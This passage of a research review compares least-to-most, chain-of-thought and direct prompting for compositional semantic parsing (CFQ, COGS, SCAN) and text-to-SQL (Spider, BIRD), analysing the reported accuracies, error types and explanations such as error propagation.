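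1. Parse the sentence grammatically. A series of prompts has Codex find the subclauses, noun phrases and verb phrases, label them, and put the verbs into a standard form. Some prompts run repeatedly. COGS sentences can contain up to 12 nested that-clauses, and one prompt removes the outermost clause each time. The result is a tree.
2. Choose exemplars that match the tree. The method first replaces words with categories, so that "What was produced by a art director that M1 and M2 employed" becomes "What V N that M and M V", where V is a verb, N a noun and M a named entity. Working down from the top, it looks for exemplars that share large parts of this pattern. Working up from the bottom, it then makes sure that some exemplar covers each individual phrase, preferably in similar surroundings.
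3. Turn the tree into a list of complete sentences, from simple to complex. In one example, "What was directed by M3" comes before "What was produced by an art director". Because every item is a full question, each phrase keeps enough context for the model to translate it.
4. Translate the sentences in order, adding each parse to the prompt. The last one is the original.

For CFQ, Drozdov and colleagues drew exemplars from a pool of 1,000 random training questions for each split, about 1% of the training data. Each prompt contained 4 to 35 of these, plus 12 fixed exemplars. For COGS, they picked 89 sentences by hand to cover the classes of verbs and verb phrases. Each prompt contained one to three of these, plus 28 fixed exemplars.

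Codex averaged 95.0% on the three MCD splits of CFQ (94.3%, 95.3% and 95.5%). The previous record was 90.9%, from LeAR, a specialized network trained on the full training set. On COGS, Codex scored 99.2%, compared with 97.7% for LeAR and 99.5% for a T5 model trained on additional generated examples.

The COGS score doesn't show how much splitting helps, because Drozdov and colleagues ran no direct or CoT prompts on COGS for comparison. They also raised the score from 97.8% by adding any missing closing parentheses to the end of each parse. On CFQ, where they did run baselines, dynamic least-to-most prompting scored 94.4%, compared with 87.2% for the CoT prompt with voting, and took less than half the time. But the two prompts also differed in how many exemplars they contained and how the method chose them.

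### What each part contributes

In a smaller experiment during development, Drozdov and colleagues added the method's components one at a time, tested each version on 100 validation questions from MCD1, and sorted the errors by type.

| Prompt | Correct | Type errors | Product errors | Direction errors | Entity errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting, exemplars chosen by tree | 55 | 24 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
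| + brackets showing the structure | 67 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| + subproblems solved in order | 83 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| + fixed exemplars with worked steps | 99 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A type error is a missing or unnecessary type clause. A direction error swaps the two sides of a relation, as in writing `influenced_by` for `influenced`. An entity error confuses two people. For example, in a question about a costume designer who is a film director's parent, Codex made one person both designer and director.

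Product errors come from lists. One question asks whether M2's "editor, director, star, art director, and cinematographer" also produced, directed and edited both M0 and M1. The reference has five clauses for M2 and six for M0 and M1, since three verbs apply to each of the two films. Codex wrote nine of the 11 clauses, omitting `?x0 directed M2` and `?x0 edited M2`. These are the only M2 clauses whose verbs also appear in the clauses for M0 and M1.

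Bracketing the phrases hardly reduced these errors, but solving simpler questions first eliminated them. This makes sense because the simpler questions have shorter lists, and the model can extend a parse that already has the right clauses. The brackets give it the same grammatical information but no intermediate parses. So for this type of error, showing the model how to split the question was not enough, and it also had to translate the parts separately.

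With 100 questions, the margin of error is large. If the rows were independent samples, the 16-point rise from 67 to 83 would have a 95% margin of about 12 points, and the 12-point rise from 55 to 67 would be within its margin of 13. The disappearance of all ten product errors is harder to attribute to chance. The final 99% probably overstates the method's accuracy, because Drozdov and colleagues refined the method on these questions. Accuracy on the MCD1 test set was 94.3%.

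Choosing exemplars by tree does not seem to help much by itself. The direct prompt in the first row scored 55%, well below the 69.8% that direct prompting scored on a different sample of MCD1 with exemplars chosen by shared words. The two prompts also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

### Whether splitting and explaining compete

The last row of the table suggests that neither technique can replace the other. Solving subproblems in order removed the product errors but only three of the 18 type errors. The exemplars with worked steps removed the remaining 15. If those exemplars work because of their explanations, and not just because there are more of them, then splitting and explaining fix different mistakes, and the best prompt for CFQ uses both.

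Drozdov and colleagues added splitting first and never tested the worked exemplars without it, so their results don't justify crediting 28 points to decomposition and 16 to explanation. The worked exemplars might have fixed the type errors just as well under direct prompting.

The two techniques also overlap, in the sense that a list of solved subproblems is a kind of rationale that the model writes before its final parse. The CoT prompt for CFQ also divides a question into phrases. But least-to-most prompting fixes the full list of steps before any translation begins, and each step is a smaller instance of the same task, so the exemplars apply to it directly. With CoT, the model works out the steps as it writes them, and they are usually fragments that no exemplar translates on its own.

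Some evidence suggests that a fixed plan helps. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models word puzzles in which symbols stand for operations. For example, `*` before two words means "replace each with its opposite", and `#` after them means "swap them". The prompts mixed exemplars of each single operation with exemplars of both together. More combined exemplars raised accuracy on combined puzzles, but more single-operation exemplars usually lowered it. Increasing the single-operation exemplars from two to 30 per operation lowered the 13-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by 7.5 points on average. The models often performed only one of the two operations.

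Showing intermediate results in the combined exemplars did not reliably help, because the models could still match an exemplar to the wrong step. Accuracy improved when Liu and colleagues rewrote the single-operation exemplars as combined ones with a step marked as missing, which made clear where each exemplar belonged. Least-to-most prompting has a similar effect, since the model receives one subproblem at a time and only has to find the exemplars that resemble it. However, these puzzles are much simpler than parsing, and most of the models were older.

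### Later tests of composition

Work since 2022 shows more clearly what happens when models have to write a complex parse without intermediate ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to go straight from sentence to parse. They compared training the models only to imitate reference parses with following that by reinforcement learning. The table shows exact-match accuracy, with the better of two reward schemes in each case. GeoQuery is a set of questions about US geography.

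| Model and training | SCAN, length split | COGS | GeoQuery, length split | CFQ, average of MCD splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, imitation | 11.9 | 81.1 | 43.2 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1, reinforcement | 23.4 | 83.9 | 46.2 | 83.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, imitation | 18.4 | 82.1 | 28.2 | 78.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, reinforcement | 22.7 | 83.2 | 33.8 | 80.8 |

Reinforcement learning helped everywhere, but the best score on SCAN's length split, 23%, is only slightly above the 20.8% of Lake and Baroni's recurrent network. When Fu and Liu drew ten outputs per command, at least one was correct for 23.8% of commands after imitation and 24.4% after reinforcement learning, so the models had mostly learned to prefer correct parses that they could already produce. Zhou and colleagues had scored 99.7% on the same split with 22 exemplars and no training. They also used a larger model and the shorter Python notation,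 so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure the effect of splitting alone.

COGS hides much of this weakness, because 18 of its 21 test cases only put new words into familiar structures. A newer benchmark, SLOG, keeps the COGS training data and adds 17 structural cases. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) compares several trained systems on it. A Llama model got 98.1% of sentences right with three levels of nested that-clauses, but 12.1% with five to 12 levels. It scored 40.1% overall, close to a T5 model's 40.6%. Adding layers doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) cites experiments in which networks with up to 32 layers stayed near 0% on structural cases in COGS.

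The systems that handle deep nesting build the parse from many small operations. AM-Parser, which labels each word and then combines the labels by handwritten rules, parsed all the deeply nested that-clauses correctly and scored 70.8% overall. Wei's own system learns its rules from data and applies them repeatedly to neighboring words. It scored 67.3%, with 100% on the nested clauses but 0% on cases such as a prepositional phrase attached to the subject, a position that never occurs in training. On SCAN, *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.6% for a system that trained on random grammars and received SCAN's rules only at test time. None of these systems is a prompted language model, but their results fit the same pattern as the SCAN traces, with small steps carrying over to deep structures better than one large step does.

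Supplying the parts is not always enough, though. In *CompoST*, Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) tested whether models that can parse simple questions into SPARQL queries to DBpedia, a public knowledge graph, can also parse combinations of those questions. One simple question is "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?" and another is "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" Together they contain everything needed to ask who is both the spouse of Marian Shields Robinson's child and a parent of Malia Obama.

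In the easy version of the benchmark, the training questions contain up to 75% of the relations in a full question. The share is 50% in the medium version and 25% in the hard one. Schmidt and colleagues score each query by F1, which combines the share of returned answers that are right with the share of right answers that the query returns, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested five models from 2024, the largest with a published size being a 70-billion-parameter Llama. These are the best test scores for each approach:

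| Approach | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Few-shot prompting, all parts in the prompt | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuning, all parts in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The first row mostly reflects unfamiliar vocabulary, since the models often got even single-relation questions wrong. The third row is more informative because the prompt contained up to ten smaller questions with correct parses, which together covered every relation in the full question, and the models still did only moderately well. This resembles the last step of least-to-most prompting, but the jump is much bigger, since a full question has up to nine relations and the parts in the hard version can have as few as two. Schmidt and colleagues did not have the models work up through questions of intermediate size. In one family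 of questions they examined closely, a fine-tuned model did fairly well with one or two more relations than it had seen in training, but almost always failed beyond that. Least-to-most prompting should do better under those conditions because it keeps each increase small.

In CompoST, Schmidt and colleagues tried prompts with and without chain of thought, using automatic search to choose the instructions and exemplars. The best few-shot prompt used chain of thought in all three versions of the benchmark when the prompt left out the solved parts, and in none of them when it included those parts. The difference may be small, but it fits the idea that solved parts can partly replace a written rationale.

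Results on SQL are less favorable to splitting. *Rethinking Decomposition* (Liao, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a database of US bridges. GPT-4o answered 90% of questions correctly with direct prompting and 85% to 86% when the system could split them. Splitting did not significantly improve any model's accuracy.

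## The case that detailed steps spread errors: evidence from text-to-SQL

A model that writes a wrong intermediate step tends to build on it, which researchers call error propagation. Tai and colleagues use this to explain why Codex wrote fewer correct SQL queries on Spider with CoT prompting than with direct prompting. They argue that detailed steps give the model more chances to make mistakes, and that a prompt should have it break up the question without spelling out the query.

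### Five prompts for one question

Tai and colleagues picked eight exemplars at random from Spider's training set and repeated each test with five different sets of eight. Codex used greedy decoding, and the prompt listed each database's tables and columns but none of its data.

The CoT exemplars use a template to describe each clause of the reference query, in execution order. The least-to-most exemplars split questions at sentence breaks, conjunctions and prepositions, and leave out words that would give away a later step. The paper's own method, question decomposition prompting (QDecomp), uses the same subquestions, but Codex lists them all and then writes the SQL in a single output. A variant also names the columns each subquestion introduces.

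The table shows all five prompts applied to the first section's question about the names and ages of female students. Spider's full wording adds the hint "Their sex is F." The final query should be `SELECT fname, lname, age FROM student WHERE sex = 'F'` in every case.

| Prompt | What Codex should write before the final query |
|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing |
| CoT | The query takes records from the student table, keeps those whose sex column equals F, and selects the columns fname, lname and age |
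| Least-to-most | In one call, the simpler question "Show first name, last name, age for all students". In the next call, its parse, `SELECT fname, lname, age FROM student` |
| QDecomp | The simpler question, then the full question |
| QDecomp with columns | The same two questions, with `student (fname, lname, age)` after the simpler one and `student (sex)` after the full one |

### Results on Spider

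These are test-suite accuracies on the development set. The last column gives the standard deviation of the overall score across the five exemplar sets.

| Prompt | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All | Std. dev. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 86.8 | 65.3 | 50.3 | 36.0 | 63.2 | 2.5 |
| CoT | 73.9 | 64.5 | 44.6 | 23.4 | 56.8 | 5.8 |
| Least-to-most | 88.1 | 68.7 | 52.9 | 39.5 | 66.0 | 2.5 |
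| QDecomp | 89.8 | 71.3 | 53.1 | 38.6 | 67.4 | 1.9 |
| QDecomp with columns | 89.6 | 74.1 | 52.4 | 38.1 | 68.4 | 2.1 |

CoT prompting scored 6.4 points below direct prompting, and its accuracy varied much more with the choice of exemplars. If we treat the exemplar sets as independent samples, the 95% margin of error for that gap is about 7 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The 5.2-point gain from QDecomp with columns is less likely to be due to chance, with a margin of about 3.5 points. QDecomp and least-to-most prompting differ by only 1.4 points, so solving each subquestion in a separate call had no visible benefit.

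The exact size of the CoT loss is also uncertain, because CoT scored lower on a single database than on the test suite, which is normally the harder test. On the single database, Tai and colleagues measured 53.9% for CoT and 68.7% for direct prompting. The two scoring procedures may have handled some of the CoT parses differently.

### Which queries suffer

Spider's development set has 248 easy, 446 medium, 174 hard and 166 extra-hard questions. Codex therefore got about 32 fewer easy questions right with CoT than with direct prompting, along with 4 fewer medium, 10 fewer hard and 21 fewer extra-hard ones. Nearly half of the total loss came from easy questions, and Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO*, cite the experiment roughly as evidence that detailed reasoning can amplify errors on simpler queries. CoT also hurt on the most difficult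 queries, though, where Codex solved over a third fewer than with direct prompting.

If errors propagate, losses should grow with the length of the rationale. If each step is right 95% of the time, a two-step rationale is entirely right 90% of the time and a six-step one 74%. The losses follow this pattern on medium, hard and extra-hard queries, at 0.8, 5.7 and 12.6 points. But CoT also lost 12.9 points on easy queries, which need the fewest steps. Codex may have imitated the longer exemplars and added steps that an easy question didn't need. Tai and colleagues suggest that a mix of easy and hard exemplars reduces such redundancy, but they did not try the mix with CoT.

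They also scored the parts of each query separately. A part counts as correct if it matches the reference or if the whole query passes the test suite.

| Prompt | SELECT | WHERE | GROUP BY | ORDER BY | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 89.8 | 66.1 | 74.7 | 83.0 | 84.2 |
| CoT | 83.5 | 70.7 | 67.1 | 72.8 | 76.9 |
| Least-to-most | 90.0 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 82.4 | 84.3 |
| QDecomp with columns | 91.4 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 85.3 | 86.0 |

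CoT raised the score on the WHERE clause, which holds the conditions on rows, by 4.6 points. Every other prompt with steps raised it by at least as much. Writing out the conditions separately therefore seems to help, whether the model describes the query or breaks up the question.

The scores fall on grouping, sorting and the choice of output columns. CoT rationales usually cover these after the conditions, so the drops fit the idea that mistakes accumulate along the rationale, but only loosely. Rationales often cover SELECT last, yet its score fell less than that of ORDER BY.

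### From a wrong step to a wrong query

Tai and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "Which dogs are of the rarest breed? Show their names and treatment dates." Codex's rationale joins the tables for dogs, breeds and treatments, groups the results by breed, sorts the breeds by number of dogs in descending order, and selects the breed name and treatment date. The SQL then carries out this plan exactly:

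- It returns the names of breeds, while the question asks for the names of dogs.
- Descending order puts the most common breed first.
- Nothing limits the result to one breed, so the query lists them all.
- Grouping by breed leaves one row per breed, which hides the other dogs and their treatments.

In the reference query, a nested query finds the code of the rarest breed, and the outer query lists the names and treatment dates of dogs with that code. Codex's rationale is a flat list of operations, with no step for finding the breed before listing the dogs. Splitting the question into "What is the rarest breed?" and "Which dogs belong to it?" would suggest the nested query.

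The example shows that Codex followed a bad plan, but it doesn't show that writing the plan caused the error. Codex also has to choose columns, grouping and sort order under direct prompting, and it might have made the same choices there. Error propagation explains the lower score only if Codex makes these choices less accurately in prose than in SQL, or if it would have corrected some of them without the written plan. Codex was trained on code, so describing a query in English may have been less familiar than writing it in SQL. A better test would take the questions Codex answers correctly under direct prompting and count how many it gets wrong after writing an incorrect step.

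The example for least-to-most prompting is "How many United Airlines flights go to City 'Aberdeen'?" Codex reduced it to "How many United Airlines flights go to City?", removing the name of the city but leaving the word "City". It then parsed the simpler question as a search for flights whose destination airport is called "City":

`SELECT count(*) FROM flights WHERE airline = 'United Airlines' AND destairport = 'City'`

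For the full question, Codex copied this query and changed only "City" to "Aberdeen". The result is still wrong because the flights table holds codes for airlines and airports, not names. The reference query joins it to two other tables to look up the codes, but the simpler query left out those joins, so the copy did too.

However, GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake without any intermediate steps. When Zhang and colleagues asked it for the flight numbers of flights leaving Aberdeen, it searched for an airport called "Aberdeen". After they added three rows from each table to the prompt, it looked up the airport code by city. So the model made the mistake because it didn't know what the columns contained. *DIVER* (2026), which describes a system that checks the database while reasoning, similarly reports that models reasoning without such checks often invent column names or values.

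Missing data doesn't seem to explain most of Codex's errors, though. In a separate test with four exemplars, Tai and colleagues added sample rows, column types and links between tables to the prompt. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points with least-to-most prompting and by 0.2 with direct prompting, and fell slightly with both versions of QDecomp. They did not include CoT in this test.

### Subquestions with many valid parses

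Least-to-most prompting did worse than direct prompting on two smaller collections of questions, one about the film database IMDB and one about the review site Yelp. The table gives test-suite accuracy with four exemplars.

| Prompt | GeoQuery | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 61.0 | 73.3 | 45.3 |
| Least-to-most | 61.0 | 58.8 | 36.7 |
| QDecomp | 64.8 | 77.9 | 48.4 |
| QDecomp with columns | 75.8 | 73.3 | 49.2 |

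Tai and colleagues give the example "Find all movies that were produced by Netflix", which is split into "Find all movies" and then the full question. "Find all movies" has many valid parses, because several tables and columns could supply the answer. Codex has to output one of them before it processes the next question, which is about producers. A parse can therefore be correct for the subquestion and still be a poor starting point for the final query. This problem doesn't arise in SCAN, because every subcommand has exactly one correct output.

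With QDecomp, Codex writes all the subquestions before any SQL, so its output already mentions the producer when it selects the tables. This fits the higher scores on IMDB and Yelp and suggests that the order of splitting the question and translating it into SQL matters.

Part of the loss may come from using only four exemplars. On Spider, least-to-most prompting also scored lower than direct prompting with four exemplars (62.1% versus 63.9%) and scored higher only with eight. But that gap is 1.8 points, compared with 14.5 on IMDB and 8.6 on Yelp.

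### Whether detail is to blame

Tai and colleagues attribute the poor CoT scores to the amount of detail in the steps, but their own results make that doubtful. Adding column names to QDecomp makes its steps more detailed, yet accuracy rose by 1 point on Spider and 11 on GeoQuery, though it fell by 4.6 on IMDB. The steps also differ in content, since CoT describes operations on tables and QDecomp restates parts of the question. To isolate the effect of detail, they would have needed to compare short and long versions of the same kind of step.

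The results on Spider Realistic also fit poorly with the explanation that detailed steps spread errors. This set of 508 Spider questions removes or rephrases direct mentions of column names, which makes the right columns harder to find. If the explanation were right, detailed steps should contain more errors and CoT should fall further behind direct prompting. Instead, the gap in test-suite accuracy was only 0.7 points (50.3% for CoT and 51.0% for direct prompting), though CoT was still nine points behind when queries were checked on a single database.

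Exemplars also had a large effect. When all eight were extra hard, direct prompting fell to 58.2%, while QDecomp with columns scored 68.8%, doubling its lead to more than ten points. Tai and colleagues left CoT out of their tests of exemplar difficulty and number, so the evidence against CoT comes from one kind of prompt on two versions of Spider. Codex became unavailable before they finished all their tests, which makes an exact replication difficult.

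### Other step styles with GPT-3.5

*Divide and Prompt* (2023) and *SelECT-SQL* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) also tested few-shot prompts on Spider's development set. Both used GPT-3.5 Turbo, as Zhang and colleagues did in most of their tests. The table gives execution accuracy, with each query run on a single database.

| Study | Steps in the exemplars | Direct | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Divide and Prompt* | General step-by-step reasoning | 72.9 | 60.3 |
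| *Divide and Prompt* | The query, one clause at a time | 72.9 | 74.3 |
| *Divide and Prompt* | Relevant tables and columns | 72.9 | 74.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Phrases matched with columns, average of 15 settings | 79.1 | 79.2 |
| Shen and Kejriwal | Subquestions with partial queries | 73.1 | 73.8 |
| Shen and Kejriwal | Restated question, then tables and columns, then the query | 73.1 | 79.4 |

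With the same model and benchmark, the effect of steps ranges from a loss of 12.6 points to a gain of 6.3, so the content of the steps evidently matters a great deal. Scores without steps also differ by six points, probably because the studies use different exemplars and present the schema differently, so scores from different studies aren't directly comparable.

The large loss in *Divide and Prompt* affects different queries than the loss Tai and colleagues found, although the two results look alike. General reasoning lowered the score by 19.7 points on easy queries, 15.7 on medium ones, 5.1 on hard ones and only 1.2 on extra-hard ones. Errors that build up over many steps would cause larger losses on harder queries. The share of queries that the database could run also fell, from 98.2% to 92.6%, which could account for up to 5.6 points of the loss. Exemplar quality is another possible cause,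 because GPT-3.5 wrote the general reasoning while the researchers wrote the other steps by hand.

The clause-by-clause prompt is closest to the CoT prompt that failed with Codex, but it slightly raised accuracy, so going through a query clause by clause is not harmful in itself. It worked best with SELECT last, which is close to execution order. One difference is that GPT-3.5 wrote pieces of SQL, while Codex wrote English descriptions and then had to translate them.

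Another result in *Divide and Prompt* supports Tai and colleagues. The prompt did worse when the steps had to name each relevant table and column than when they named only the relevant table and listed all its columns. In the second version, the model doesn't choose columns until it writes the query, so an early mistake can do less damage.

The wording of Zhang and colleagues' rationales is also tentative, with certain columns described only as ones that "may be used". With these rationales, test-suite accuracy rose in ten of 15 paired settings and fell in five. The changes ranged from −1.1 to +2.4 points and averaged +0.6. The best score of the 15, 71.4%, overstates the typical benefit. The rationales helped more on Spider-Syn, which replaces words in the benchmark's questions with synonyms, raising accuracy from 54.5% to 59.3%. Both these rationales and Tai and colleagues' CoT steps come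 from templates, so template wording alone can't explain the poor results with Codex.

Shen and Kejriwal obtained the largest gain with a single exemplar. Its rationale restates the question in database terms, identifies the tables and columns, and shows how to combine them. Accuracy rose at every difficulty level, by 8 points on easy queries and about 4 on extra-hard ones. With three exemplars, the method scored 76.6% and direct prompting scored 70.2%. Prompting with subquestions and partial queries scored 67.2%, below direct prompting. Least-to-most prompting also scored below direct prompting on IMDB and Yelp.

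Without exemplars, telling GPT-3.5 to follow nearly the same plan had no effect. It scored 72.1% both when it wrote the query directly and when the prompt told it to consider the objective, the tables and the columns first. With an instruction to think step by step, it scored 73.9%. Shen and Kejriwal conclude that overly prescriptive prompts may reduce performance, but the gap between the two instructions is only about 19 questions. The success of their structured exemplar suggests that GPT-3.5 benefited from seeing the plan carried out.

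### Results with newer models

The baselines published with BIRD in 2023 show only small effects from step-by-step prompting without exemplars. On the development set, this prompting raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 24.1% to 25.9% when the prompt left out BIRD's notes on outside knowledge, but lowered it from 37.2% to 36.6% with the notes. On the hidden test set, it raised accuracy by 2.2 points without the notes and by 0.8 points with them.

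*ExCoT* (Zhai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found losses with more recent models. It compared direct SQL with what it calls zero-shot CoT, a short passage of reasoning before the query. The table gives execution accuracy before further training.

| Model | BIRD, direct | BIRD, CoT | Spider, direct | Spider, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.4 | 52.6 | 78.8 | 77.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 58.9 | 54.1 | 79.3 | 77.8 |
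| GPT-4o | 54.7 | 54.0 | 76.5 | 76.0 |

CoT scored lower in all six comparisons. With CoT, the two open models each answered over 70 fewer of BIRD's 1,534 development questions correctly. GPT-4o answered about ten fewer, a difference too small to mean much given the errors in BIRD's annotations. One row of the open models' Spider results may be a copying error, because the two models' CoT scores are identical to two decimal places in both accuracy and the share of runnable queries.

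On BIRD, all three models produced more runnable queries with CoT but fewer correct ones. For Qwen, the runnable share rose from 89.3% to 94.1%. The reasoning therefore seems to have introduced errors in the queries' meaning, which is at least compatible with error propagation. Zhai and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning overlooks how the tables depend on one another. Training the models to reason reversed the drop in accuracy.

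Long rationales can also lower a score by exceeding the output token limit. In the first version of *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, 508 of one model's 1,534 outputs on BIRD hit the 1,024-token limit in the middle of written reasoning. The paper had attributed a 13-point drop to the compressed format in which the provider ran the model, but later withdrew that claim. Zhang and colleagues guarded against truncation by allowing 750 tokens for outputs with rationales and 150 for those without.

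Recent systems still use detailed plans, usually with some check on the result. In *SQL-of-Thought*, a model writes a query plan in words, turns it into SQL, and revises the query if it fails. On 100 Spider questions, removing the plan lowered accuracy from 95% to 90% with Claude 3 Opus and from 89% to 88% with GPT-5. These differences are small. The scores may also be too high because, according to the method section, revision starts when a query's result differs from the reference answer, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. Still, the results don't suggest that the plan did harm.

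*From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes how CHASE-SQL has a model reason through scanning, filtering, joining, aggregating and selecting columns. This is nearly the same order as in the prompt that failed with Codex. But CHASE-SQL also generates queries in two other ways, and a model then compares the candidates in pairs, so a wrong step in one rationale may not determine the final answer.

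## The case for direct answering from input-output exemplars

Losses from reasoning can be explained by error propagation, where the mistakes are in particular steps. Another possible explanation is that a language model learns a rule from exemplars better when it doesn't have to put the rule into words. Under direct prompting, the model only has to continue a series of inputs and outputs (implicit rule learning). If it reasons first, it has to describe the pattern (explicit rule learning), and it may describe the pattern poorly even when it could have continued it correctly.

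Comparisons with people provide some evidence for the distinction. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found that some models learn logical rules from labeled exemplars about as well as people do, but noted that the models may be using functions that nobody could express in words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues chose six tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate, and found that CoT can lower models' scores on such tasks too.

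Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, make the fullest case for direct answering, and their tests include SCAN and COGS.

### How the two prompts differed

Zheng and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on nine datasets with 8,594 questions in all. In each dataset, a definite rule turns inputs into outputs, and the model has to work out the rule from two to 14 exemplars. Four datasets consist of text: SCAN, COGS, MiniSCAN and SALT, which turns English sentences into an invented language. Another four use grids or rows of symbols, and the last uses lists of numbers.

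MiniSCAN resembles SCAN but uses nonsense words, so a model can't rely on knowing what "twice" means. In one prompt, "schwuen" becomes "bleently", and "schwuen glaently" becomes "bleently bleently bleently". The model has to infer that "glaently" repeats the previous word three times.

The direct prompt asked for the answer without explanation, and the CoT prompt asked the model to reason first. Both required output in JSON, a format with named fields, and the CoT prompt had an extra field for the reasoning. Both prompts used the same exemplars, which contained no reasoning steps.

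Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this is not few-shot CoT in Wei and colleagues' sense, because the exemplars contain no steps. Their comparison measures the effect of adding an instruction to reason to an ordinary few-shot prompt, so it can't show whether well-written steps, such as those Drozdov and colleagues used for CFQ, would have beaten direct prompting on the same questions.

The COGS prompt also differs from a typical parsing prompt by describing the exemplars as "grids/lists" connected by an underlying pattern, without mentioning logic or meaning. A text-to-SQL prompt names a language the model has already learned, so the model has much less of a rule to infer from the exemplars.

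### Accuracy on the text datasets

Across all nine datasets, direct prompting averaged 30.1% and CoT prompting 25.0%. Two prompts more elaborate than CoT did even worse. ReAct, which has the model alternate between thoughts, actions and observations, averaged 22.1%. Tree-of-Thought, which has it imagine three experts discussing the question, averaged 20.4%.

The table gives average accuracy on the four text datasets and the number of models that scored higher with CoT.

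| Dataset | Exemplars | Direct | CoT | Models better with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 5 to 8 | 62.79 | 60.04 | 4 of 16 |
| MiniSCAN | 14 | 20.88 | 17.18 | 3 of 16 |
| COGS | 10 | 19.73 | 14.88 | 0 of 16 |
| SALT | 4 | 37.72 | 34.15 | 3 of 16 |

The SCAN result is weak. CoT raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 6.4 points and lowered DeepSeek-V3's by 10.2. If we treat the models as independent samples, the average loss of 2.75 points has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points, so it could be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues add that some models may have seen SCAN in training.

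COGS gives much clearer evidence, because CoT lowered every model's score, by an average of 4.9 points with a margin of about 2.2. DeepSeek-V3 lost the most, falling from 30.8% to 14.0%. On MiniSCAN, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost more than 15 points and together accounted for over half of the total loss.

All the COGS scores are far below the 99.2% that Codex reached with handpicked exemplars. Ten sampled exemplars can't cover the benchmark's verbs and sentence structures, so the COGS result comes from prompts that omit much of what the model needs.

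Zheng and colleagues put the relative advantage of direct prompting over CoT at 10.4% on text and 41.9% on symbols, but they seem to have calculated the two figures differently. Based on the averages in the study's code repository, HKUST-KnowComp's *CoT-ICL-Eval*, the gap is 10.4% of the direct score on text and 41.9% of the CoT score on symbols. As shares of the CoT score, the figures are 11.6% and 41.9%. The contrast is smaller in absolute terms, at 3.7 points on text and 6.3 on symbols, partly because scores were lower on the symbolic datasets.

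### Distance from the exemplars

A rationale puts text between the exemplars and the parse. Zheng and colleagues call the amount of this text the contextual distance, and suggest that the text interrupts the series the model is supposed to continue. They tested the idea in two ways, each with six models.

In one test, the models wrote irrelevant text before answering. They either recited one, two, four or eight Shakespeare sonnets, at about 150 tokens each, or counted down from 50, 100, 200 or 400, at about three tokens per number. This put 150 to 1,200 tokens before the answer, compared with 150 to 500 for a typical rationale. Accuracy generally fell as the text got longer, except when the models counted down on COGS. There they often refused to start from 200 or 400, so they did not produce the longer texts.

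On COGS and the small grid puzzles of MiniARC, the models did better after reciting or counting than after reasoning, even when the irrelevant recited or counted text was longer than the reasoning. Distance alone therefore can't explain the loss from CoT, and something in the reasoning itself must have hurt performance.

The test may also overstate the effect of distance, because reciting a sonnet is a second task that could interfere with the answer in other ways. On SCAN, CoT outputs averaged 135 tokens, less than one sonnet. Wei and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy on word problems when LaMDA wrote dots before its answer, though a row of dots is far shorter than a sonnet.

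In the other test, Zheng and colleagues moved the models' rationales ahead of the exemplars and had the models answer directly. The reasoning was still in the prompt but no longer came between the exemplars and the answer. Accuracy was substantially higher than with CoT prompting but lower than with direct prompting.

Zheng and colleagues credit the rise to the shorter distance, but they also used GPT-4o mini to remove the conclusions from the rationales, many of which already contained an answer, before putting them in the new prompt. A model that had reached a wrong answer could then give a different one. To separate the two effects, they would have needed to delete the conclusions while leaving the rationales in their original place.

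The effect of distance might also be smaller in few-shot CoT. When every exemplar has a rationale between its input and its parse, a new rationale continues the pattern instead of interrupting it. However, the rationales make the exemplars longer, which puts the earliest ones further from the new parse.

### Stating a rule and applying it

To find out why the reasoning hurt performance, Zheng and colleagues tested two abilities separately on MiniSCAN and List Functions, a dataset of number lists. In the inference test, a model saw the exemplars and had to state the rule. In the execution test, it saw the correct rule and had to apply it to a new input. They checked the rules for List Functions by running them as Python programs. For MiniSCAN, Qwen 2.5 72B judged the models' written rules and agreed with human judges 97% of the time.

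On both datasets, models were worse at stating rules than at applying them. If CoT prompting amounts to stating a rule and then applying it, its accuracy should be close to the share of questions on which a model can do both. The two figures were close on List Functions. On MiniSCAN, the models did both correctly on only 5.32% of questions, but their CoT answers were right on 16.65%.

More than two-thirds of the correct CoT answers on MiniSCAN therefore came from questions where the model had failed to state the rule, failed to apply it, or both. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model still learns the rule implicitly while it reasons, and that this often leads to a correct answer despite a bad explanation. They call this a "hybrid mechanism" in the journal version of the paper.

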